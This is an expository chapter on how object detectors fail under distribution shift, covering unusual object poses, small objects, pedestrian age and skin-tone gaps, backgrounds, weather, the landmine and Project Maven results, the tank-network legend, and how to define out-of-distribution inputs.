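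Adding the difficult poses to the training data worked well only for the objects used in training. A retrained network's error rate on random poses of those objects fell from 99.7 to 6.7 per cent. On seven other objects of the same classes, it fell only from 99.8 to 89.2 per cent. Each class had only one 3D model in the training data, so the network saw a single school bus from every side and apparently learned only what that bus looks like. A team that fills gaps in its training set with rendered trucks therefore needs many truck models as well as many angles.

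### People, vision networks and language models

Training on larger photograph collections helped more. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022), by Abbas and Deny, describes very large networks trained on very large datasets as "quite robust". One of them, SWAG, was trained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures.

Ollikka and colleagues then compared such networks with people. They rendered 51 kinds of object without a background, upright and in random rotations, and offered two names for each picture, so guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. Twelve people saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and twelve others for 150, and all of them later saw it again without a time limit. The researchers gave the same pictures and names to five vision networks and to seven models that link images with language, five of which appear in the table.

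| Viewer | Upright, % correct | Rotated, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| SigLIP | 98.0 | 84.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2 | 45.8 |

The best of the five vision networks, SWAG, scored 70.1 per cent on objects turned by large angles. A viewer would do about as well as the networks by recognising a third of these objects and guessing the rest. When the researchers turned the objects by only 10 degrees, all five networks scored above 90 per cent, so the large rotations caused the drop.

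The selection of pictures made the test harder for networks than random poses would have been. Ollikka and colleagues used another network, EfficientNet, to pick the rotations, and it had got almost half of the chosen ones wrong. It fails on only about 14.5 per cent of random poses. The five networks averaged 80.0 per cent on the rotations that EfficientNet had got right and 54.2 per cent on the others. Reweighting these scores to match EfficientNet's failure rate on random poses gives about 76 per cent, still far below people's score.

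When people saw each picture for only 40 milliseconds, they lost their advantage and did about as well as the vision networks, though they got different pictures right. With no time limit, they took two seconds on average, which is often too long for a driver but acceptable for someone checking still pictures from a drone.

Gemini's result shows that a learned function can handle unusual poses almost as well as people do, at least when choosing between two names. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that language models can reconsider a picture in light of the names offered, or that Gemini's training data was different. The first explanation isn't enough by itself, because the Claude models had the same opportunity and did badly. All these models are at least two years old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The benchmark *Rotated, but How Far?* (October 2026) tests a related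 skill, judging how an object has turned between two views, but not whether a model can recognise a truck on its side. On average, the twelve models tested detected that an object had turned 87.8 per cent of the time, but they estimated poorly how far it had turned.

### ObjectNet

Computer models leave out clutter, poor cameras and the variety of real objects. To build the ObjectNet dataset, used in the earlier experiment with 50 copies of one network, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid people to photograph things in their own homes. A phone app told each worker which object to fetch, which of four kinds of room to put it in, how to turn it, and which of three angles to photograph it from. The app chose these settings at random. It showed no example of the object, so that workers would not look for one particular version. About half of the 95,824 pictures failed the checks, often because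 the worker had photographed a screen, and 50,000 remained.

On the 113 kinds of object that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, six well-known classifiers scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet. Barbu and colleagues call these models detectors, although they don't output bounding boxes. Seven people who labelled the pictures were right about 95 per cent of the time.

The drop can't be attributed to orientation, because room, rotation, camera angle, objects, phones and clutter all varied together. Barbu and colleagues tried to separate the controlled factors and report, for one classifier, a gap between the best and worst settings of about 20 points for rotation and 15 each for background and camera angle. But they ranked the settings within each class before averaging, which produces a gap even between settings that make no difference. With about 164 pictures per class and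 an average accuracy of 29 per cent, a rough calculation suggests that chance alone would produce a gap of about 10 points between three camera angles and slightly more between four backgrounds. The figures are therefore weak evidence about how much each factor matters.

The classifiers also had to find the right object in pictures that often showed several. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021), by Ali Borji, reports that accuracy rose by 20 to 30 percentage points when the pictures were cropped to a box around the object. One network named 27 per cent of bananas correctly in whole pictures and 70 per cent in cropped ones. Even with cropping, accuracy stayed well below the level on ImageNet.

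Object detectors search for the object themselves, so they are a better test of what remains. Borji (2022), in *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection*, tested two detectors trained on COCO on 5,875 ObjectNet pictures of 29 kinds of object. The average precision of EfficientDet fell from 51.2 on COCO to 23.9, and that of DetectoRS from 49.1 to 20.3. Nearly all the objects in ObjectNet are large, so the fairer comparison is with large objects on COCO, where the two detectors score about 65, over 40 points higher than on ObjectNet. Some of this loss arises because each ObjectNet picture has only one labelled object, so a correct box around another object of a known class counts as a false alarm.

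Classifiers have since improved greatly on ObjectNet, and the best no longer show large losses on it. *Perception Encoder* (2025) describes a model trained on 5.4 billion captioned images that scores 88.2 per cent on the 113 shared classes and 79.0 per cent on all 313, without any training on ObjectNet. Five other models of this type score between 73.0 and 82.2 per cent in the *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025). In 2019, ResNet-152 scored 29 per cent on the shared classes. The 2019 and 2025 tests may differ in how many names the model could choose from, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 60 points. These results do not apply to a small detector trained only on COCO or on the truck team's own pictures.

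### Fewer pixels per object

The length of an object in the picture is roughly

pixels = f · length / distance,

where f is the focal length of the camera measured in pixels. With f = 1,000, a truck 8 metres long and 2.5 metres wide covers 80 by 25 pixels from 100 metres up. From 300 metres it covers about 27 by 8. Three times the distance leaves a ninth of the pixels, and the gap between cab and cargo bed may shrink to less than one.

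Networks lose further detail during processing. Many shrink the picture in steps until each cell of the coarsest grid covers 32 by 32 pixels, so the whole truck fits into one cell along with some road. Tiny objects can also drop out of the loss during training, as in the older YOLO models. Scoring is stricter for small objects too. A box two pixels too far to the side has an intersection over union of 0.85 for the truck 25 pixels wide, but only 0.6 for the one 8 pixels wide.

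COCO reports average precision separately for small objects (area under 32 × 32 pixels), medium objects, and large objects (area over 96 × 96 pixels). The table compares Borji's two older detectors with the largest models from *Real-Time Object Detection Meets DINOv3* (2025) and *Le-DETR* (2026).

| Detector | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| DetectoRS | 29.9 | 53.0 | 65.2 |
| EfficientDet | 35.7 | 55.8 | 64.8 |
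| DEIMv2-X (2025) | 39.2 | 62.8 | 75.9 |
| Le-DETR-X (2026) | 38.1 | 59.6 | 71.4 |

Recent detectors still score about half as high on small objects as on large ones. From EfficientDet to DEIMv2-X, the score rose by 11.1 points for large objects and by 3.5 for small ones. The comparison is a little unfair to the newer model, which is built for speed and processes images at a lower resolution.

DEIMv2 takes its image features from DINOv3, a network trained on a very large collection of unlabelled images. Compared with the previous version, this raised the detector's scores by 1.4 points for medium objects and 1.7 for large ones, but left its score for small objects essentially unchanged. *Real-Time Object Detection Meets DINOv3* attributes the difference to DINOv3's features, which represent the overall content of a scene well but its fine details less well.

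These scores do not isolate the effect of size. Small objects in COCO are often partly hidden or belong to different classes from the large ones, and they are harder to label exactly. The scores also come from COCO's validation images, which developers can use to choose settings. Robinson and colleagues give the example of D-FINE, which builds on RT-DETR. Its developers tuned it on those images, and it did worse than RT-DETR on a separate collection of test sets.

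A common remedy is to train at several scales. The training program randomly enlarges or shrinks each picture, so one photograph supplies trucks of many sizes. Many designs also combine fine and coarse grids when they place the boxes. Resizing fills gaps between the sizes in the original pictures, and it should help the truck team if its drone photographed trucks from 100 metres and now flies at 200. It can't restore detail the camera never recorded. A truck 8 pixels wide is blurred when enlarged to 25, and the picture doesn't show where the cab ends. To capture that detail, the team needs a longer lens, a better camera or a lower flight. Otherwise, it has to limit the altitude in its ODD.

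### New variants of a known class

A class name such as "truck" covers things that look quite different. Training favours features that trucks in the training set share and other objects in it lack. If all those trucks have a cab in front of a separate cargo bed, a detector can score well by responding to that arrangement and then miss a tanker or a three-wheeled cargo vehicle. A person who knows what trucks are for would probably recognise both. The seven new objects in the experiment by Alcorn and colleagues were unseen variants of this kind, and the network trained on difficult poses still failed on most of their poses.

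Objects of the same type also vary from place to place. In 2019, Terrance de Vries and colleagues at Facebook tested publicly available recognition systems on photographs of household items from homes around the world. Accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower for homes with a monthly income below $50 than for those above $3,500, and 15 to 20 points higher for the United States than for Somalia or Burkina Faso. They found that the gaps came mainly from differences in how the objects look (dish soap is a bar in some homes and comes in a bottle in others) and in where they appear (a toothbrush may be kept outside the bathroom).

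Photographs from the same project, Dollar Street, are still difficult. The largest model in *Perception Encoder* scores 62.3 per cent on them, compared with 85.4 per cent on ImageNet. From the smallest version of the model to the largest, the score rises by 16 points on the shared ObjectNet classes and by 10 on Dollar Street. These scores aren't separated by country or income, so they don't show whether the difference in accuracy between rich and poor homes has narrowed.

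### Pedestrians by age and skin tone

In pedestrian detection, the unfamiliar variant can be a type of person, such as a child. Xinyue Li and colleagues (2023) labelled the apparent age, gender and skin tone of people in four collections of street pictures, then ran eight pedestrian detectors on the pictures. The detectors' miss rate was about 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults.

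Size probably explains part of this gap. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an adult 1.75 metres tall is at least 50 pixels high up to a distance of 35 metres, but a child of 1.1 metres only up to 22 metres. Children may also be rarer in the training pictures, and their proportions differ from those of adults. To separate these causes, researchers would have to compare children and adults of the same height in pixels. If the gap disappeared, a better camera would help more than additional pictures of children. Whatever the cause, the miss rate that matters for a child in front of a car is the one at the child's actual distance.

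The evidence on skin tone is less consistent. Benjamin Wilson, Judy Hoffman and Jamie Morgenstern (2019) divided pedestrians in the driving dataset BDD100K into lighter and darker skin tones and found average precision about five points lower for the darker group. Neither the time of day nor partly hidden bodies explained the difference. The first version of the study by Li and colleagues also reported a gap of 7.5 points, but the summary of the revised version emphasizes age and no longer mentions the skin-tone gap.

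Skin tone is hard to study because labellers often can't judge it at night or at a distance, so the people they can label are mostly near and well lit. Clothing also covers most of the body, and its contrast with the background may affect detection more than the skin does. Detectors and training sets differ too, so a gap found in one study may not appear in another. The age gap is larger than the skin-tone gap and has a plausible mechanism, but developers have good reason to measure both gaps on their own detector.

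### The Air Force's missile test

An often-repeated military example involves an unnamed, experimental US Air Force target-recognition program. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, described it in public remarks reported in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) listed the article in its 13 December news digest.

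According to Simpson, the program first searched for one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor that viewed the scene at a slant. It then searched for several missiles in data from another sensor, which viewed them from almost straight above. He said that the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time", but that its confidence was 90 per cent. He blamed the low accuracy on the training data.

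Later versions of the story changed the details. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* described the target as a surface-to-air missile. Military Times wrote that the program had scored 25 per cent "in real conditions", but Defense One describes a test and does not mention field use.

Even the original account leaves out most of what an engineer would need, including the number of test images, the score under the original conditions, the type of sensor and the design of the program. "Accurate" could refer to missiles found, correct boxes or whole images. If the program had been correct in five of 20 independent test cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its accuracy would run from about 9 to 49 per cent.

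The test changed the viewing angle, the sensor and the number of missiles together, and the missiles may also have covered fewer pixels, so the result does not show which change caused the failure. Writers often blame the viewing angle. That is plausible, because going from an oblique to a near-vertical view is a rotation in depth, which hides the missile's side and exposes its top. To find the cause, the Air Force would have had to change one condition at a time, for example by recording a single missile from above with the first sensor. Simpson's published remarks do not mention such a test.

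## Changes in the scene: lighting, weather and background

A detector can fail even when only the object's surroundings differ from those in training. The truck team's drone has photographed trucks on sandy tracks, mostly in clear weather. The operators now want to fly in a province where the roads run through grassland and fog is common.

### Sand as evidence of a truck

Suppose the team first trains a classifier that only decides whether a picture contains a truck. The table shows the number of pictures in each of three sets and the number of errors that two rules would make on them. The shape rule labels a picture "truck" when it detects the shape of a truck, and the sand rule does so whenever the ground is sandy.

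| Set of pictures | Truck on sand | Truck on grass | Empty sand | Empty grass | Errors of the shape rule | Errors of the sand rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Training set with exceptions | 950 | 50 | 50 | 950 | 0 | 100 |
| New province | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 0 | 1,000 |

On the first set, the loss favours neither rule, as with the trucks' hard shadows. In the new province, the sand rule does no better than chance. The exceptions in the second set favour the shape rule only if it fails on fewer pictures than the sand rule, which fails on 5 per cent. If trees and distance cause the shape rule to fail on 8 per cent, the sand rule fits the training set better. A function that combines both clues will usually fit better than either rule.

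Researchers call this shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as real-world use. It attributes many failures of deep networks to this one problem.

A detector is less exposed to this problem than a classifier because it has to place a box. Every picture of a truck on sand also shows plenty of sand without a truck, and the loss penalises boxes there, so a detector can't reach a low loss by responding to sand alone. But sand can still raise the score of anything on it that vaguely resembles a truck, and a truck on grass may score too low to pass the threshold.

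### Swapping the backgrounds

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) measured how much classifiers depend on backgrounds. They sorted ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle, then cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other pictures. In one test set, each new background came from a picture of the same class, so a bird might be pasted onto the sky from another bird picture. In a second set, the background came from a random class. The table gives the results for two ResNet-50 models trained on different data.

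| Training data | Original pictures, % correct | Background from the same class, % correct | Background from a random class, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 96.2 | 82.3 | 76.3 |
| Only pictures of the nine classes | 96.3 | 89.9 | 75.6 |

The difference between the last two columns shows the effect of a misleading background, which is 6.0 points for the first network and 14.3 for the second. Across all the networks tested, this effect ranged from 6 to 22 points. The drop from the first column to the second comes largely from the cutting and pasting, and for the network trained on all of ImageNet, it is larger than the drop between the last two columns. Without the same-class set, the background alone would have appeared to cause a loss of 20 points.

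Backgrounds contain useful information. Xiao and colleagues trained networks on backgrounds alone, and these networks classified 40 to 50 per cent of pictures correctly, compared with 11 per cent for guessing. For 87.5 per cent of the objects, the researchers also found at least one background that made a classifier name the background's class instead of the object's. That figure is based on the worst of many backgrounds for each object, so it does not predict how often a classifier will fail in an ordinary new place.

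Xiao and colleagues also estimate that classifiers need the background to get about 35 per cent of the pictures right. This is probably too high for better-trained networks. The estimate counts pictures that a network gets right with the original background but wrong with a random one, and the second network in the table gets only 24.4 per cent of all pictures wrong with random backgrounds. A random background can mislead a network as well as remove a helpful clue. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) avoids misleading scenery by using plain black, plain white and noise backgrounds as controls.

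Changing the training data reduced the dependence on the background. When Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects with random backgrounds, its accuracy on such pictures rose by 17.3 points, but it did worse on the original pictures, where the background helps. Similarly, if the truck team added pictures of trucks on grass and of empty sand, its detector would depend less on the ground but might do worse on the old sandy tracks.

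### Camera traps in new places

Pasted pictures look artificial, so a test in real places is more convincing. Biologists record wild animals with camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or movement. The background at each location stays nearly the same, and no photographer chooses the shot.

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used 57,868 such pictures from 20 locations in the American Southwest. They used ten locations for training, nine for testing at new places, and one for choosing between versions of the model. At the ten training locations, they trained on pictures from even days and tested on pictures from odd days. The same kinds of animals appeared throughout, and their overall mix was similar in both test sets.

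| Task | Familiar locations | New locations |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the animal in the whole picture, % wrong | 19.1 | 41.0 |
| Naming it in a picture cropped to the animal, % wrong | 8.1 | 19.6 |
| Detection, average precision | 77.1 | 70.2 |
| Detection, using the most confident box in each burst of pictures | 84.8 | 84.1 |

Cropping removes most of the background, yet the error rate still more than doubles at new locations. The background within the crop may explain part of this, but the locations also differed in camera angle and type, and some cameras used infrared light while others used a white flash. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these differences.

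The detectors lost only about seven points, and almost nothing with the best picture from each burst. This fits the expectation that having to place a box makes the background a less useful shortcut. They were still far from reliable, since only about 1 per cent of the boxes were correct at a threshold low enough to find 95 per cent of the animals.

More pictures from the same locations helped little. Accuracy on cropped pictures from new locations was 80.6 per cent with a quarter of the pictures from each training location, 83.0 per cent with half and 83.4 per cent with all of them. Going from two to ten training locations also made little difference, although Beery and colleagues expect the gap to narrow with many more than ten. Beery, Morris and Yang note in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (2019) that accuracy can fall "catastrophically" in a new region, where unfamiliar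 species add to the unfamiliar backgrounds. Their solution is to use a general animal detector first and then train a classifier on a small set of labelled pictures from the new region.

### Artificial damage and real weather

Weather is hard to test cleanly because a snowy street also has different traffic and people in different clothes. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, therefore altered existing test pictures by computer. They applied 15 kinds of damage, including blur, noise, fog and snow, at five strengths each. The objects and labels stayed the same, so any drop in the score comes from the damage. They averaged the score P over all 75 versions,

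mPC = (1/15) · Σ (1/5) · Σ P(c, s),

where c is the kind of damage and s its strength, and divided the result by the score on clean pictures. The table gives the results for Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, trained separately on each dataset without any of this damage.

| Dataset | Clean pictures | Damaged pictures | Share of the score retained, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | 80.5 | 48.6 | 60 |
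| COCO | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50 |
| Cityscapes | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33 |

The PASCAL scores use a more lenient box criterion than the COCO and Cityscapes scores, which probably accounts for part of PASCAL's lead. Cityscapes also contains many small objects. On COCO, four versions of Faster R-CNN with increasingly powerful networks each lost about 18 points on damaged pictures, so the better versions remained better.

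Michaelis and colleagues argue that computer-generated snow is a useful stand-in for real snow, because detectors that improved on artificially damaged pictures also improved in real rain, snow and darkness. They checked this on *BDD100K* (2018), which labels its driving pictures by weather and time of day. They trained detectors on clear or daytime pictures and tested them on rainy, snowy or night ones.

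The choice of test pictures affects what such an experiment can show. *Assessing Domain Gap for Continual Domain Adaptation in Object Detection* (2023) also stays within BDD100K, with clear daytime as the source and seven other combinations as targets. These include clear nights and snowy nights, so researchers can separate the effect of darkness from that of snow. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) trains on clear daytime pictures from BDD100K but tests on fog, rain, snow and night in another collection, ACDC. A drop in performance there can also come from different cameras, roads and labelling habits. To isolate the effect of the weather, researchers would need to compare the results with those on clear daytime pictures from ACDC.

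Some methods adapt a daytime detector to the night, and *Large Self-Supervised Models Bridge the Gap in Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (2025) reports a gain of 9.2 per cent over an earlier method.

### Information the camera did not record

A detector can miss a truck in fog because the picture contains too little information to detect it, or because the learned function doesn't use the information that is there. More training pictures can help only in the second case.

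In a simple model of fog, the difference in brightness between an object and its background shrinks with distance:

C(d) = C₀ · e^(−βd),

where C₀ is the difference in clear air, d the distance and β the density of the fog. Michaelis and colleagues also tested detectors on a foggy version of Cityscapes with β between 0.005 and 0.02 per metre. Take the densest fog and a truck that is 50 brightness levels lighter than the road, on a scale from 0 to 255. From 100 metres away, the difference is still about 7 levels. A detector trained in clear weather may not respond to such faint edges, and foggy training pictures could teach it to. From 200 metres away, the difference is less than one level, and random noise in the sensor will usually swamp it. The team would then have to fly lower or use another kind of sensor.

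Cameras can lose information at night. *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation* (2026) describes the night pictures in BDD100K as much darker, with harsh bright lights and a low dynamic range (the span of brightness a picture can show). Where a headlight drives pixels to their maximum value, the picture shows nothing behind the glare.

A longer exposure gathers more light but causes motion blur, which *WildIng* (2026) lists among the problems of camera-trap pictures. If the drone flies at 15 metres per second at a height of 100 metres, and its camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the ground moves through the picture at 150 pixels per second. A 0.001-second exposure then blurs the ground by 0.15 pixels, while a 0.1-second exposure blurs it by 15 pixels, more than half the width of a truck.

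The team can find out which problem it has by showing people images of the trucks the detector missed. If people can see the trucks, the images contain enough information to detect them. In one example, Michaelis and colleagues added snow to a picture, and Faster R-CNN missed objects that people could still see clearly. If people can't see the trucks either, the test is less conclusive, because a network might use differences too faint for people to see.

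A fair comparison between people and the detector would show both the same single pictures. In the camera-trap study, biologists identified hard-to-see animals by comparing neighbouring pictures, so some labelled animals may be unrecognisable in the one picture that the detector processes. Training would not correct the detector's misses on those animals, but processing several pictures together might.

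### Landmines in Italy and the United States

Recent detectors still lose accuracy when the scene changes. *SULAND_v2* (Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues, 2026) compared 35 detector versions from nine families on pictures, taken by a ground robot, of two types of imitation landmine lying on the ground. The pictures from Italy all show grass and gravel, and are divided into 22,756 for training, 2,836 for validation and 3,743 for testing. A second test set contains 4,436 pictures from the United States.

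The researchers fine-tuned every detector only on the Italian training pictures. The table gives average precision at an IoU threshold of 0.5, and recall at a confidence threshold chosen using the Italian validation pictures.

| Detector | Parameters, millions | Average precision, Italy | Average precision, US | Recall, Italy, % | Recall, US, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RF-DETR-Large | 135.2 | 88.0 | 79.9 | 80.5 | 67.5 |
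| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 60.2 | 86.5 | 74.6 | 78.5 | 57.5 |
| D-FINE-Large | 31.1 | 77.7 | 56.9 | 72.6 | 53.7 |
| D-FINE-XLarge | 62.5 | 77.9 | 44.9 | 76.4 | 36.1 |
| YOLO26-XLarge | 55.6 | 90.2 | 47.7 | 81.6 | 31.6 |
| YOLO26-Nano | 2.4 | 87.4 | 23.5 | 78.5 | 19.4 |
| YOLOv12-Small | 9.2 | 90.8 | 47.0 | 84.7 | 39.7 |
| RT-DETR-XLarge | 65.5 | 78.8 | 18.7 | 70.2 | 18.4 |

All 35 detectors had lower average precision on the US pictures. YOLOv12-Small, the best in Italy, fell to 15th place. Even RF-DETR-Large, the best in the US, missed almost a third of the mines there.

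Larger models did not consistently do better. YOLO26 improved with every increase in size, but D-FINE-XLarge scored 12 points lower in the US than the smaller D-FINE-Large. The researchers trained each version only once, with the same random seed. The experiment with 50 copies of ResNet showed that copies of one network can differ more on unfamiliar pictures than on familiar ones, so small differences in the US scores may be due to chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap of over 60 points between RF-DETR-Large and RT-DETR-XLarge. RF-DETR uses image features from DINOv2, a network trained on unlabelled pictures, but the much older Faster R-CNN came close to its score, and the study does not isolate the cause of the gap.

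The US pictures differ in slope, vegetation, camera angle, distance, and the size and colour of the mines, as well as in background. The test set has 4,436 pictures, but they come from only ten folders of video frames, so it contains far fewer independent cases than pictures.

Faulty labels had earlier made the drop look worse. The first version of the dataset had the two mine types swapped in the US labels. Five YOLOv8 detectors averaged 10.1 on the US pictures with these labels, and correcting the swap raised the score of the same output to 35.0. After Lekhak and colleagues revised all the labels and retrained the detectors, the average was 42.9 in the US and 87.5 in Italy. Developers should therefore check the labels before blaming a detector for a very low score in a new place.

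### Project Maven in snow

Project Maven is a US military programme, launched in 2017, that develops software to find objects in drone and satellite images. In February 2024, Bloomberg reported that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time and Maven about 60 per cent. On a snowy day, Maven's figure could fall to 30 per cent.

These figures come without the number of images, the sensor type, the false-alarm rate or the share of snowy images in the training data. The 84 per cent does not measure soldiers' performance in snow, so it can't show whether people could still see the tanks.

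Snow was probably rare in Maven's early data, since the first version went to the Middle East in December 2017. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites a Defense One report that this version identified people, vehicles and types of building in drone video with about 80 per cent accuracy. Finding a vehicle is easier than recognising a tank, so this figure does not show that Maven later got worse. *Inside Project Maven, the US Military’s Mysterious AI Project*, a Bloomberg podcast, reports that the project at first lacked a store of labelled images of tanks and weapons. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise in which the software picked out a decommissioned tank in satellite images, but the exercise took place on a summer evening in North Carolina.

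The war in Ukraine was the first chance to test Maven in a conventional ground war between two armies, according to the Kyiv Independent. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven, says the algorithms performed poorly in Ukrainian snow and on Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Training one algorithm could take 10,000 labelled images, and the military kept about two dozen of more than 1,500 algorithms for use in Ukraine. The review does not independently confirm the Bloomberg figures, because Manson also reported on Maven for Bloomberg. Both accounts make it plausible that snow reduced accuracy, but neither gives a controlled measurement.

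### The network that learned the weather

A much older story about tanks is often told as a warning about shortcuts. In a common version, the US Army trained a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees. The network did perfectly on photographs held back from training, then failed on new ones. All the pictures with tanks were taken on cloudy days and all the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

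Nobody has found evidence that this happened. Gwern's *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects dozens of versions of the story, which disagree on almost every detail. In some, the photos show tanks in sunshine and empty woods under cloud. In others, the network learned the time of day or a difference in how the film was developed.

The story was already in print in 1992, in an article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who called it a "legend". Hubert Dreyfus retold it without that word in a book the same year. In *Detecting Tanks*, jefftk considered whether the story came from a widely used set of military images, but the 1992 article ruled that out.

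The tank story most likely began with a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked in the early 1960s. In a 2013 email, he recalled a talk in Los Angeles about a network that detected tanks. He had pointed out there that the picture with tanks was evidently taken on a sunny day and the one without them on a cloudy day, and suggested that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. He did not claim that anyone had tested this.

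Gwern suspects the talk was about work by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who built a system to recognise tanks in aerial photographs for the US Army. Kanal later wrote that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. The project's processing also removed overall brightness from the pictures, which makes the supposed mistake unlikely. Because the reports were secret, Fredkin's question may have turned into a reported failure as people retold it, but this is conjecture.

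Gwern also argues that a modern network is unlikely to fail in exactly this way. Developers usually vary the brightness of training pictures, and a detector that had learned only overall brightness could not put a box around a tank. He thinks shortcuts do occur but are less serious than the story suggests, because networks usually keep some of their accuracy on new datasets. The camera-trap results are consistent with this view. The landmine results are less reassuring, because a detector that finds 18 per cent of the mines has kept some accuracy but is of little use for clearing a field.

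Documented shortcuts can replace the tank story. Gwern cites a 2019 study by Lapuschkin and colleagues in which an older type of image classifier recognised horses by a copyright watermark on the photographs.

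## Telling when an input is unlike the training data

The truck team cannot photograph every kind of truck in every light, weather and place. It considers an easier safeguard, a program that flags each image unlike the training data so that a person can check it. The team first has to decide what makes an image unlike the training data.

### Four meanings of resemblance

Whether an image resembles the training data depends on how resemblance is defined. Suppose a technician changes the camera's exposure so that every pixel is 30 levels brighter, and the camera then records a familiar truck driving along a familiar road at noon. The image resembles the training data if we compare the objects in it, but it may not if we compare pixel values.

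The simplest way to measure how unlike two pictures are is to compare their pixel values. A colour picture of 640 by 640 pixels has 1,228,800 values, and raising each by 30 moves the picture a distance of 30 × √1,228,800, or about 33,000, from the darker original. Painting over the truck in the original with the colour of the road moves the picture by only about 3,900, because the truck covers just 80 by 25 pixels and is 50 levels lighter than the road. By this measure, the original is much closer to a picture of an empty road than to a brighter picture of the same truck.

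A second definition of distance compares features, the numbers the network's inner layers compute from a picture. If the team varied the brightness of its training pictures, the features may hardly change with exposure. But this distance ignores anything the features don't represent. If a picture of a burnt-out truck produces the same features as one of a boulder, it will be close to the training pictures of boulders, and the program won't flag it.

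By a third definition, a picture resembles the training data if it is likely under the training distribution. No training picture had the new exposure, so the picture taken with it has a probability near zero. But the team has to estimate that probability with a second model. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) cites reports that such models can give a high probability to images that are nothing like the training images.

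The fourth definition depends on whether the picture falls within the ODD, the written conditions of use. The team's ODD specifies place, altitude, time of day and snow but not exposure, so the picture is inside it. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, distinguish the ODD from the part of it that a model has learned. For a European car that reads traffic signs, a Chinese sign is outside the ODD, while a rare European sign is inside it but may appear in too few training pictures for the model to learn it. The model may also fail to learn a sign because of the training settings developers chose. Hodge and colleagues also list camera faults, such as blur, among the causes of covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the right answer for each input stays the same.

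The operators need to know whether the detector's output for this picture is right, and none of the four definitions measures that. The detector may find the truck easily under the new exposure and miss another truck in an ordinary picture.

### Interpolation in high dimensions

Learned functions are often said to interpolate well between their training examples and extrapolate badly beyond them. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, tested this idea using a common geometric definition. A new point x counts as interpolation if it lies in the convex hull of the training points x₁, …, x_N, which means that it is a weighted average of them:

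x = Σ wᵢ xᵢ, with every wᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ wᵢ = 1.

For a single number, such as altitude, the hull of 100 and 300 metres contains every value in between. With more dimensions, the hull contains a smaller share of new points. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the chance that a new point lies in the hull of N earlier ones tends to 1 if N is greater than 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if N is smaller. For d = 100, that threshold is about 11 trillion points, and a picture has over a million dimensions.

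Balestriero and colleagues took the 512 features that a network trained on ImageNet computes for each picture, picked some at random, and checked how many test pictures lay in the convex hull of the training pictures. The result was much the same as with pixels, even though features have fewer dimensions.

| Dataset | 10 features, % in hull | 20 features, % in hull | 30 features, % in hull |
|---|---|---|---|
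| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95 | 52 | 14 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR) | 92 | 21 | 0 |
| ImageNet | 90 | 26 | 1 |

They conclude that networks in use almost always extrapolate, and that whether a picture lies in the hull does not predict how well a network will do on it.

The convex hull therefore doesn't work as a definition of resemblance. It excludes a noon picture from the team's next flight as well as a night picture, although the detector misses far more trucks at night. It can also include pictures that are too dark for the detector. If the training set contains one black frame, taken with the lens cap on, then every uniformly darkened copy of a training picture is a weighted average of that picture and the black frame, so it lies in the hull.

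Detectors can still do worse on inputs unlike their training data, whether those inputs fall inside the data's convex hull (interpolation) or outside it (extrapolation). The landmine detectors trained on Italian pictures, for example, did worse on pictures from the United States.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, disputes the conclusion that networks extrapolate. He trained small networks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, and compressed the 128 features of their last inner layer into eight numbers, or even four, without reducing accuracy. In the compressed space, most test pictures lay in the hull of the training pictures. Balestriero and colleagues had warned that compression can produce this result artificially. When they compressed the corners of a high-dimensional cube into two dimensions, the compressed version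 no longer showed that each corner lies outside the hull of the others.

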